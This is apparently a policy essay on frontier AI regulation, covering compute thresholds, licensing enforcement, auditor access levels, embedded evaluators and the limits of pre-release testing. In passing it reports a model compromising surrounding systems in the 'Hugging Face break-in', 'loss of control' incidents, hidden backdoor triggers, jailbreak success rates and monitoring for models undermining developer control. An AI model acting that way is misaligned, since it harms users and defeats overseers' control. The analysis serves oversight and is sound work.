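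The thresholds go out of date, however, and the FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to review them at least every two years but allows the Under Secretary only to raise them, not lower them. The bill also tells the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of improvements in algorithms. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the computing threshold.

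Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 after about 27 months, because a tenfold fall is about 3.3 halvings. If the capability were dangerous, the law would not cover most of the developers who could by then afford it, and Congress would have to pass a new one to reach them.

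As chips get cheaper, more companies cross any fixed threshold, including some whose models are by then ordinary. A regulator that had to supervise all of them would have less time for the most capable models. Officials therefore need a power to raise the threshold, but this is no reason to deny them the power to lower it. A bill could limit that second power by requiring evidence that smaller models had become dangerous.

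### Capability gained after pretraining

A threshold based on training compute works best when more compute reliably produces a more capable model. For several years, developers got most of their gains by using more compute in *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained further to reason before answering, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results.

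Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Models of this kind also do better when they get more time to think about a question. A training threshold does not count the computing power used for that thinking, because it is used after training.

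DeepSeek, a Chinese company, gives a sense of the size of the gap. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters in use times the number of text pieces the model reads. DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and read 14.8 trillion pieces of text:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

This is about a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. DeepSeek then trained V3 further to produce R1, a reasoning model that rivalled o1 at mathematics and programming. In 2025, the company reported that this extra training cost $294,000.

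The FRONTIER Act resolves part of the difficulty by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. It does not settle several other questions that Ball and Ramakrishnan raise, including whether the first model's computing counts when it writes the examples on which a second model trains, and whether lost work counts twice when a training run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy. A company close to the threshold has an incentive to choose the answers that keep it below.

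The bill also does not require big companies to cover their small models in their frameworks. OpenAI would presumably be in the top tier, but its framework would have to cover only its models that exceed 10^26 operations. OpenAI could leave out a model like o1-mini, even with an IVO already examining the company.

A law could cover models based on their dangerous capabilities instead of computing power, for instance by including any model that substantially helps a novice make a pathogen. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a developer could then stay outside the law by not looking for those capabilities. Letting officials designate a model, as in Europe, removes some of the incentive not to look, but the officials still need test results from someone. Caputo adds that they must know which companies to watch, which becomes harder if cheaper methods let many more companies build capable models.

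### Whether anyone could enforce a licence

Some critics object to licensing developers at all, not only to where the line falls. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argue that no government could enforce a licence for long. Criminals would not apply for one, so officials would have to find unlicensed training runs. They could make data centres report customers who use very large amounts of computing. But as training gets cheaper, the runs that matter get smaller, and officials have to watch more computers in more countries. Several organisations have also published their full code and training methods, so the knowledge needed to train a model is public.

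Their evidence on cost came partly from image recognition, where the cost of training a system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. They also estimated that anyone could train Falcon, then one of the best open language models, for less than $1 million, but that assumes a low rental price for chips. Falcon's developers used 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours, which comes to $0.8 million at the lowest rental price quoted and $2.3 million at the highest. A medium-sized company could afford either sum.

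Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that even monitoring data centres would not be enough. Computer games run on the same kind of chip as AI training, and volunteers could link their home computers over the internet to train a model. To stop them, a government would have to monitor personal computers.

Figures since 2023 support the claim about falling costs. Altman said that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had cost more than $100 million to train. Less than two years later, DeepSeek put the final training run of V3, a model at least as capable, at $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and staff. Know-how has also spread quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that nearly every other frontier company, including Google and DeepSeek, copied the approach behind o1 within a year. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by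 about four months on average across general tests, but the lag may be longer or shorter for a particular danger, such as help with a cyberattack.

The cost of building the best model, however, has risen. Belfield expected the largest training runs to cost billions of dollars, then tens of billions, and thought that by 2030 one run might need as much electricity as a city of a million people. Regulators could find a project of that size without searching private homes. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms at the frontier in 2025.

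Home computers could not easily replace such a data centre. If a gaming chip performs 3 × 10^13 useful operations a second, reaching 10^26 operations would take about 390,000 chips running day and night for 100 days, and slow home connections would raise that number. Volunteers have joined large computing projects before, so this is conceivable, but a campaign to recruit them would be hard to keep secret.

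So a government can probably enforce rules on the leading companies while they lead, but it probably cannot keep others from getting a capability once it has become cheap. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, saying that a licence above a high computing threshold might be more feasible and would gain a few years at most. Their argument is also weaker against audits, because an auditor checks a company that operates openly, and the audit can be useful even if it never catches a criminal.

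They also warn that licensing could increase the risk. If only a few companies may build the best models, thousands of applications will depend on the same ones, and a single security flaw could expose them all. They would rather have many academics, companies and non-profit groups develop and test advanced models. Shared flaws are a real concern, but the FRONTIER Act would not limit how many companies may build models, so the warning applies to it only to the extent that its costs drive developers away.

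### Foreign developers and published weights

The FRONTIER Act applies to companies "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which would include a Chinese developer with American customers. If the developer ignored the law, the government could seek a fine, but collecting it would be difficult if the developer had no staff or property in the United States. A developer that only posts its parameters online for anyone to download may have no American customers, so the threat of losing them may not deter it.

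Belfield suggests using access to chips instead. Few companies make the most advanced ones, so governments could require developers to accept oversight before acquiring large numbers of them, and could refuse exports to countries without a similar regime. American policy in 2026 shows how hard this is to do consistently. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November barring Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries. But by May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

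Domestic open-weight models also pose a risk, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The July bill treats publishing the parameters of an existing frontier model as a substantial modification, so the developer must assess the risk again and publish a new report. But the report can appear on the same day as the parameters, so an outsider who finds a serious mistake in it will be too late to stop the model from spreading.

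### What a delay is worth

Supporters of licensing can accept that capabilities will spread and still want to slow that spread. Suppose a new model is very good at finding software flaws, and hospitals need six months to find and repair their own with it. If criminals get an equally good open-weight model after four months, the hospitals are exposed for two months. A rule that delays criminals' access by another two months removes that exposure.

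The rule helps only if defenders keep their access in the meantime. If it delays the hospitals and the criminals equally, the hospitals are still exposed for two months, only later. Early access for defenders may therefore do more good than a general ban on release. If the criminals' model comes from a foreign developer that the rule does not bind, holding back the American model makes things worse, because it delays the hospitals' repairs but not the criminals' attacks.

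Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a related case for delay on 30 November 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he suggested that developers might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build still more advanced ones. He said the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But he rejected a full pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. If competitors abroad kept working, a 90-day wait would use up most of a four-month lead.

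### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover developers rather than models. American law already treats many banks and insurers this way, because their products change quickly and a failure in one part of the firm can make a safe product dangerous. In their sample wording, a company is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The FRONTIER Act has a lower spending threshold of $1 billion over 36 months, or about $333 million a year, but adds tests of computing power and revenue.

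One advantage is that nobody has to decide what counts as a new model. A covered developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found, whether they came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or a hundred small models working together. The law could also cover dangers that are not in a model, such as a developer letting a spy steal a secret training method or failing to vet an employee who then sabotages its security systems.

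Companies might try to avoid coverage by splitting their spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts have long experience of seeing through such arrangements, and that an attempt would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. The July bill adds together the revenue and spending of affiliates, but it defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this could leave out a parent that owns its AI subsidiary directly. That is probably a drafting error, but lawyers might exploit it.

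One objection to a spending threshold is that it covers too little. If models well behind the frontier can help someone make a biological weapon, supervising the five or ten biggest spenders will not prevent it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and argue that the leading companies would still need supervision because new dangers are likely to appear at those companies first.

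Any threshold therefore involves a trade-off between reducing risk and burdening smaller developers. Suppose six leading developers each have a 0.5 percent chance a year of contributing to a $10 billion catastrophe, and 24 smaller ones each have a 0.1 percent chance. An outside check costs $5 million a year per developer and halves the chance. Checking the six leaders costs $30 million and prevents $150 million of expected damage. Checking the other 24 costs $120 million and prevents $120 million, so it only breaks even, and it may also discourage some of them from competing. But if the law exempts the smaller developers, they together account for more of the remaining risk than the six leaders do.

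## What secrecy keeps from an assessor

A law can cover the right companies and still achieve little if their assessors see only what a paying customer sees. Developers of closed models normally keep private the parameters, the training data, most internal test results, how employees use the models, and the records of what has gone wrong.

Assessors cannot retrain a model without its parameters, also called weights, so they cannot tell how easily a thief could remove its safeguards. They also cannot search them for a hidden trigger, such as a phrase that makes the model write insecure code.

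Without the training data, assessors cannot tell whether a model solved a test or remembered the answers. They also cannot check a developer's claim to have removed dangerous virology papers from the data.

When internal test results are secret, a developer can choose which ones to publish. Suppose it runs 40 tests and publishes the 12 most reassuring results. Outsiders could repeat those 12 tests and confirm every number without learning that the other 28 exist.

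Companies often start using models internally long before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, pointed out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants assessors to work inside the companies.

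*Incident records* show how often safeguards fail and what the company does about it. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general says the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet, and an assessor who knows only about the incidents in the newspapers cannot check the number.

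### From black-box access to staff interviews

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued for deeper access on the grounds that testers who can only send a model inputs and read its outputs miss failures, cannot study the model's parts separately, and learn little about how to fix what they find.

Testers with *black-box access* can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, for example by getting it to write a working cyberattack, but they cannot prove that it lacks one, because an attempt they didn't try might work. If the model refuses all of 10,000 harmful requests, a standard statistical rule gives testers 95 percent confidence that it complies with fewer than about 3 in 10,000 requests of the same kind. A model that receives a million such requests a day could still comply nearly 300 times a day. Attackers also succeed more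 often than average, because they keep rewording a request until it works.

*Grey-box access* lets testers see some of what happens inside the model, such as the activity of its artificial neurons and the probabilities from which it picks each next word (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*). Suppose a model has a 0.05 percent chance of complying with a particular request. Black-box testers who repeat the request 1,000 times have about a 60 percent chance of seeing only refusals. Grey-box testers can see from the probabilities that the model would sometimes comply, but they still cannot tell what it would do after someone retrained it.

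*De facto white-box access* lets assessors run any procedure on the model but not take a copy away. They can retrain it on a few hundred harmful examples and see whether it stops refusing harmful requests. They can also calculate how each small change to a request would alter the answer, and use this to search for attacks systematically. They can therefore verify or refute a claim that the safeguards withstand small-scale retraining, but they cannot verify that the developer has no other, more dangerous model.

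Under *full white-box access*, assessors have a copy of the model's parameters. They can run the same experiments on their own machines, where the developer cannot watch or interfere. This lets them verify that the results come from the model they were promised. But nobody can certify that a capability is absent by reading billions of parameters, and even testers with full access miss some risks.

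With access to *documents and staff*, assessors can use release records and interviews to verify that a developer delayed a launch until the model had passed the required tests, but they cannot verify anything that nobody wrote down and no employee will mention. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025 using unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

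A developer could hand over every parameter of its public model while its employees used a stronger one that the assessor had never heard of. Readers of the assessment would then get the wrong idea of the company, even if every finding about the public model was correct. The assessment could also go out of date as soon as the developer loosened a filter or gave the model a new tool.

### Four levels of assurance

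*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The first two are mainly for finding mistakes, and the higher two are meant to find deliberate deception as well.

| Level | Time and cost | Typical access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that take unusual skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice |
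| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; samples of training records; past incidents; interviews across the company | Sloppy safety work; selective reporting of test results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any record or process | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
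| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also inspections at short notice and records that show any tampering | Even fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

Most assessments have not reached even the first level, AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a few got early or privileged access. Companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators check them again. Some published safety reports mentioned outside testers without naming them. Brundage and colleagues considered METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk to be among the first audits to reach AAL-1.

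They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments begin soon. Some of the contributors work for METR, Apollo and other assessors that would get more work if developers followed this advice. Their account of current access is still credible, because the people who say they can't see enough are the ones who carry out the assessments.

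Developers have more reason to worry about what assessors would see than about the cost of an audit, which is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, so a $5 million audit would add at most about 0.15 percent to that spending.

### Reasons for keeping secrets

The most serious worry about the parameters is theft, because a thief can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Every organisation that stores a copy is another target. If the developer and each assessor have a 1 percent chance of losing their copy in a year, giving copies to five assessors raises the chance of a theft from 1 percent to almost 6 percent. METR, an assessor, disclosed in 2026 that thieves had stolen a key to its account for using public models, and that attackers had later probed its systems. It believes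 they reached nothing sensitive.

The fear of theft is a good reason not to send out copies of a model, but it does not justify limiting assessors to black-box access, because they can run nearly all the same experiments on the developer's own machines.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with because an assessor can remember them after leaving. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that developers fear evaluators might take what they learn to a rival. Possible precautions included having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone stationed at one company from working at another at the same time. The second precaution would be hard to staff while so few people can do this work, and it would make companies harder to compare.

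The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If a new training method doubles a model's skill at hacking, a competitor would want to know how it works, and an assessor needs to know to predict what the next model will do. Other industries handle this conflict with confidentiality agreements and "clean teams", small groups who see the secret but take no part in decisions where they could exploit it. Brundage and colleagues propose letting part of an audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict agreement. These methods protect most secrets reasonably well, but they depend on punishing people who break the rules.

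Some information is dangerous to publish. A full record of testing a model for biological-weapons risks might include the questions that got round its safeguards and the model's correct answers, which would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. This justifies keeping the record from the public, but not from a vetted biosecurity specialist who already knows much of the science. Privacy law and export controls can also limit who sees certain data, and may prevent a foreign assessor from seeing it at all.

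Assessors need some secrecy too, because a developer that learns the test questions in advance can train the model to answer them well without making it any safer.

### Checking a model without seeing it

Engineers have tried to protect both sides' secrets with a *secure enclave*, a sealed part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner cannot read. The developer sends in the model and the assessor sends in the test, both encrypted. The chip issues a signed statement identifying the program it is running, so each side can check that they agreed to it. The enclave then decrypts the model and the test, runs the program, and releases only the agreed results.

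OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The method suits a fixed test better than an investigation, because an assessor who gets a strange result will want to follow it up, and the developer may have to approve each new program.

Cryptographers have another approach, the *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The developer first publishes a digital fingerprint that commits it to one model. It then runs the model on test questions and produces a mathematical proof that the model with that fingerprint got, say, 99 percent of them right. The assessor can check the proof without seeing the model's parameters.

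*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dishonest developer can cheat many such schemes. Most of them prove only how a model behaves on one fixed set of test data, so the developer can choose training data that makes the model do well on that set and badly elsewhere. In one demonstration, a model was correctly certified as more than 99 percent accurate on the test data, but its accuracy on new examples of the same kind was below 30 percent.

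The proof was mathematically sound, but the assessor had assumed that a good score on the audit data meant a good model. Luck and colleagues give stricter definitions of what a certificate should guarantee and prove that their general protocol meets them. A sensible precaution in any such scheme is to draw the test questions at random after the developer has committed to the model. A model that is right 30 percent of the time would then have almost no chance of scoring 99 percent on 1,000 questions.

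Even a perfect proof covers only what someone can express as a calculation. A developer could use such a proof to show that its model refused 95 percent of a list of requests, but not that its managers would cancel a launch if the figure were 60 percent. To judge what the managers would do, an assessor has to read the developer's records and talk to its staff.

### What developers have opened voluntarily

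Developers have given some outsiders access without being legally required to. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models wrote before answering.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate on its premises. They initially had two days, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) There was so much material to analyse in that time that the investigators gave much of the work to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

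In September 2026, Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These *embedded evaluators* would work inside the company for weeks or months, so they could follow a model through its training instead of testing it at the end. Amodei said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Reuters' sources said both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic answered that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

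Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings.

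Other evaluators at Anthropic get less access. The company plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of a risk report, started in that tier.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

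- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine their developer's control, in training, in tests and in internal use.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and will probably also test the systems that monitor its models.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
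- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and correct training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit.

Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read employees' internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Boise State Public Radio reported both views in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry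 it won't be enough* (2026).

The rule on interviews could matter most. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says her team skipped a safety test. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can find no record of it, Apollo cannot publish what she said. It can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

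Employees may also be afraid to talk to assessors. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn, and two said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, an assessor who depends on interviews will learn less if staff think they could be fired for talking.

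Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and thought its assessors well chosen, but judged that it did not fulfil Altman's promise. That seems fair, because the assessors can examine unreleased models and training records that outsiders rarely saw a year earlier, but they can't investigate everything the evidence points to.

### What a legal right would add

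The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give an IVO access to unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time, according to Rep. Trahan's office. An IVO that discovered a second model halfway through its work could ask for the records without negotiating a new agreement. A developer that refused would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day.

A legal right of access would help most where a company has something to hide. Careful developers may give assessors access anyway, partly to show that they are careful. A developer with an embarrassing incident record has good reason to offer a six-week project on another subject, and under a voluntary scheme nobody can make it do more.

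The right would also have limits. Developers might argue that "materials" and "records" do not include a model's parameters, or the computing power needed to run experiments on them. A company earning $30 million a day could afford to pay the penalty to keep a valuable enough secret. Managers who know that an outsider can read every memo may write fewer of them. An assessor with a legal right to everything might then see fewer frank discussions than METR sees by invitation, which is one reason to protect staff interviews as well as access to documents.

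An assessor can also use its report to respond to a refusal. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors, like financial auditors, count it against a company when it withholds evidence without a good reason. If the developer will not show its incident records, the auditor should write that it could not rule out serious incidents, and why, rather than that it found no evidence of them.

### Reading a redacted report

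Even an assessor who has seen all the evidence may not be able to publish it. The public reports under the July bill would be redacted, and the voluntary agreements also let developers remove confidential information. Readers would have the assessor's conclusion and some of its reasoning, but might not have the evidence to check them.

How much the public learns from an assessment depends on who controls the redactions. Suppose 1 model in 10 has a serious weakness, and an assessor finds 80 percent of such weaknesses and never raises a false alarm. If the assessor can publish its conclusion freely, a model with a clean report has about a 2 percent chance of a serious weakness, down from 10 percent. If the developer can delete bad findings without a trace, every report looks clean and the chance stays at 10 percent, even though the assessor did the same work.

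A good compromise is to let the developer remove sensitive details and let the assessor say whether the missing details matter. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers could learn of that doubt without seeing the private data behind it.

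Readers of a redacted report still have to trust METR, because they can't use the report to check the developer for themselves. The report's value therefore depends on the assessor's competence and independence. A second assessor with access to the full evidence could reduce that dependence, but it would need the same permission to see it.

Some agreements keep whole subjects out of the public report. Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's employees can use, but it may publish results only about released models. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found a serious fault in an unreleased model like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, it could tell the committee but not the public. Under the July bill, an IVO's original report would also go to the Under Secretary, so someone outside the company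 could read about the fault and ask what the developer was doing about it.

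## Whether tests before release can catch risks that appear in use

Even an assessor with access to every parameter and record can only describe a model as it was during the assessment. Developers keep changing their models after release, and customers connect them to tools and data that assessors did not test them with. Some risks therefore appear only in use, and a certificate becomes less reliable with time.

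### Why a certificate ages

Suppose an assessor tests a model that can only write text, and certifies that it cannot carry out a cyberattack on its own. Two months later, the developer lets it run programs and browse the web. The model's parameters have not changed, but it can now carry out steps that it could previously only describe.

The software and instructions around a model can matter as much as its parameters. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise the computer systems around it during a hacking test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Certifying the model inside ChatGPT would therefore provide little evidence of how the same model behaves on a researcher's machine.

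Customers can also *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its own contracts may unknowingly make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

A wide release also brings more persistent users than any test team. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single attack gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Neon was 5.7 percent in November 2026. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would get through at least once about 69 percent of the time.

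Updates further shorten the time a certificate stays relevant. The same tracker lists a new OpenAI model on 17 November and a new Google model the next day. A thorough audit takes several months, so a developer may replace the model before the assessor finishes the report.

### How much a pass proves

A test can also give the wrong answer on the day. How far a pass should reassure anyone depends on three numbers. Write *p* for the share of models that are dangerous before testing (the base rate), *m* for the chance that a dangerous model passes (the miss rate), and *f* for the chance that a harmless model fails (the false-alarm rate). The chance that a model is dangerous even though it passed is

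P(dangerous | pass) = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

The numerator is the number of dangerous models that pass, and the denominator is the number of all models that pass. For example, if 1,000 models are tested with *p* = 5%, *m* = 20% and *f* = 5%, then 10 of the 50 dangerous models pass, as do about 902 of the 950 harmless ones. About 1.1% of the models that pass are therefore dangerous, compared with 5% of all the models tested.

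If the test misses 80 percent of dangerous models instead, 40 of them pass and the figure is 4.2 percent. The public then learns very little from a developer's certificate.

| Dangerous before the test (*p*) | Miss rate (*m*) | False-alarm rate (*f*) | Dangerous among models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 5% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 5% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 80% | 5% | 17.4% |

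The numbers in the table are invented, but the third row illustrates a real difficulty. If new models are more often dangerous than old ones, those that pass a good test can carry as much risk as the old models did with no test. An assessor who keeps the same test and pass mark from year to year may therefore be issuing weaker certificates without knowing it.

Testing also produces false alarms. In the first row, 40 dangerous models fail, along with about 48 harmless ones. Since more than half of the failures are mistakes, a failed test is a better reason to examine a model more closely than to ban it automatically.

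Test results also become outdated, which adds to these errors. Suppose that after the test, new tools and updates make 2 percent of the harmless models dangerous. The share of dangerous models among those that passed then rises from 1.1 to about 3.1 percent. Even with a perfect test before release, that share would be 2 percent, and only checks after release could reduce it further.

Nobody knows how often tests before release miss catastrophic risks. An assessor could estimate this by planting a dangerous ability in some models and counting how often testers find it, but a planted ability may be easier to find than a real one. Medicines regulators have much better figures for their own tests, which is one reason to be careful about copying their methods for AI.

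### The comparison with medicines

In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted its trials. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this approval regulation, in which the regulator makes a firm run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step.

A regulator's power to demand tests and its power to refuse approval strengthen each other. Because the regulator can refuse a product, firms follow its instructions on how to test, and they test more than they would on their own. A firm that will soon need approval for its next medicine also has a reason to be honest about the current one. That incentive could be stronger in AI, where developers release new models every few months.

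Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier AI is a weak fit for the features that make approval work for medicines, in its scope, in what regulators can observe, and in what they can enforce.

Deciding what an approval covers is harder for an AI model than for a medicine, which is the same molecule in every tablet. Developers and customers alter models by fine-tuning them or building software around them, and nobody has settled which alterations create a new product. These alterations also make evidence harder to combine, because reports from 10,000 users may concern hundreds of versions of a model, whereas reports from 10,000 patients all concern one drug. Regulators might also have to approve large training runs, because an unreleased model is worth stealing, while a failed medicine does little harm if it is never sold.

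Deciding which firms need approval is also hard. Only a few well-known companies build frontier models, but the companies that offer these models to the public may change the safeguards, and they often lack the expertise and inside information to test the result. If training gets cheaper, many small developers may also start building frontier models without the staff to run a compliance department.

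What regulators can observe depends first on the tests. Medicines regulators know where to look for most of the danger. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and decades of research have produced measurements of liver damage and estimates of its likelihood. Nobody has comparable statistics for a catastrophe caused by AI. Experts can name some possible disasters but cannot give their probabilities, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial institutions went through before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

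Regulators must also be able to see whether firms carry out the tests. Hospitals, funders and the FDA all know about a drug trial. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022 and follow hundreds of indicators for each bank every quarter. AI developers have shared much less information, and may not keep detailed records of some internal tests.

Rules are easier to enforce for medicines than for AI because a company can hardly sell a secret drug through doctors, pharmacies and insurers, whereas officials may not notice a small training run. Harm from AI may also spread from countries with weaker rules. The history of medicines is mildly encouraging here, because Europe long had weaker drug rules than the United States but moved towards the American standard rather than leading the United States to lower it.

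Carpenter and Ezell rank the lack of established warning signs for catastrophic risk as perhaps the greatest obstacle. It remains, though some of the other obstacles have shrunk since they wrote, because laws now define frontier models and several require developers to report incidents.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI, in which permission depends on evidence. They suggest regulators might reach it by learning, starting with lighter duties such as registration, incident reports and shared standards for tests. The FDA developed in a similar order. A 1906 law let the American government inspect medicines and remove them once they were on sale. The government added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof that a medicine works in 1962, after pharmacology and statistics had improved. Carpenter and Ezell admit that with this gradual approach,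 the worst harm might come before regulators have learned enough to prevent it.

*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, finds that the way medicines are regulated suits AI applications better than the general-purpose models underneath them. A regulator can compare a program that reads X-rays with the judgement of radiologists. For a general-purpose model, it would have to foresee every harm the model might do in any setting, which may be impossible. The institute suggests that financial regulation, which considers risks that spread through a whole system, may be a better guide for general-purpose models.

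This argument is strongest against a certificate that a model is safe in general. A frontier scheme can test for something narrower, such as whether a model substantially helps a novice make a pathogen. A regulator that oversees applications would also miss criminal uses.

The AI Now Institute also finds that a regulator has most power just before a product goes on sale, because the company cannot earn anything from it without permission. Once the product is on sale, the FDA can order recalls and watch for side effects, but it has much less power to act. Review before sale puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, but it happens when officials know least about how people will use a frontier model.

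Another benefit of the FDA is that the need for its approval gave companies a reason to find out how their drugs worked. Before the agency existed, they had little reason to do so, and nobody knew much about how most drugs worked. The AI Now Institute proposes requiring AI developers to document their models and training data, and to show evidence of benefits as well as harms. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would need such evidence, because it has to compare a model's benefits with its catastrophic risk.

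### What evaluations can measure

Evaluations can detect some dangers around the time of a model's release, as when the British government's AI Security Institute measured dangerous cyber capability in new models in 2026. Such results help developers decide which safeguards a model needs and who should have access to it.

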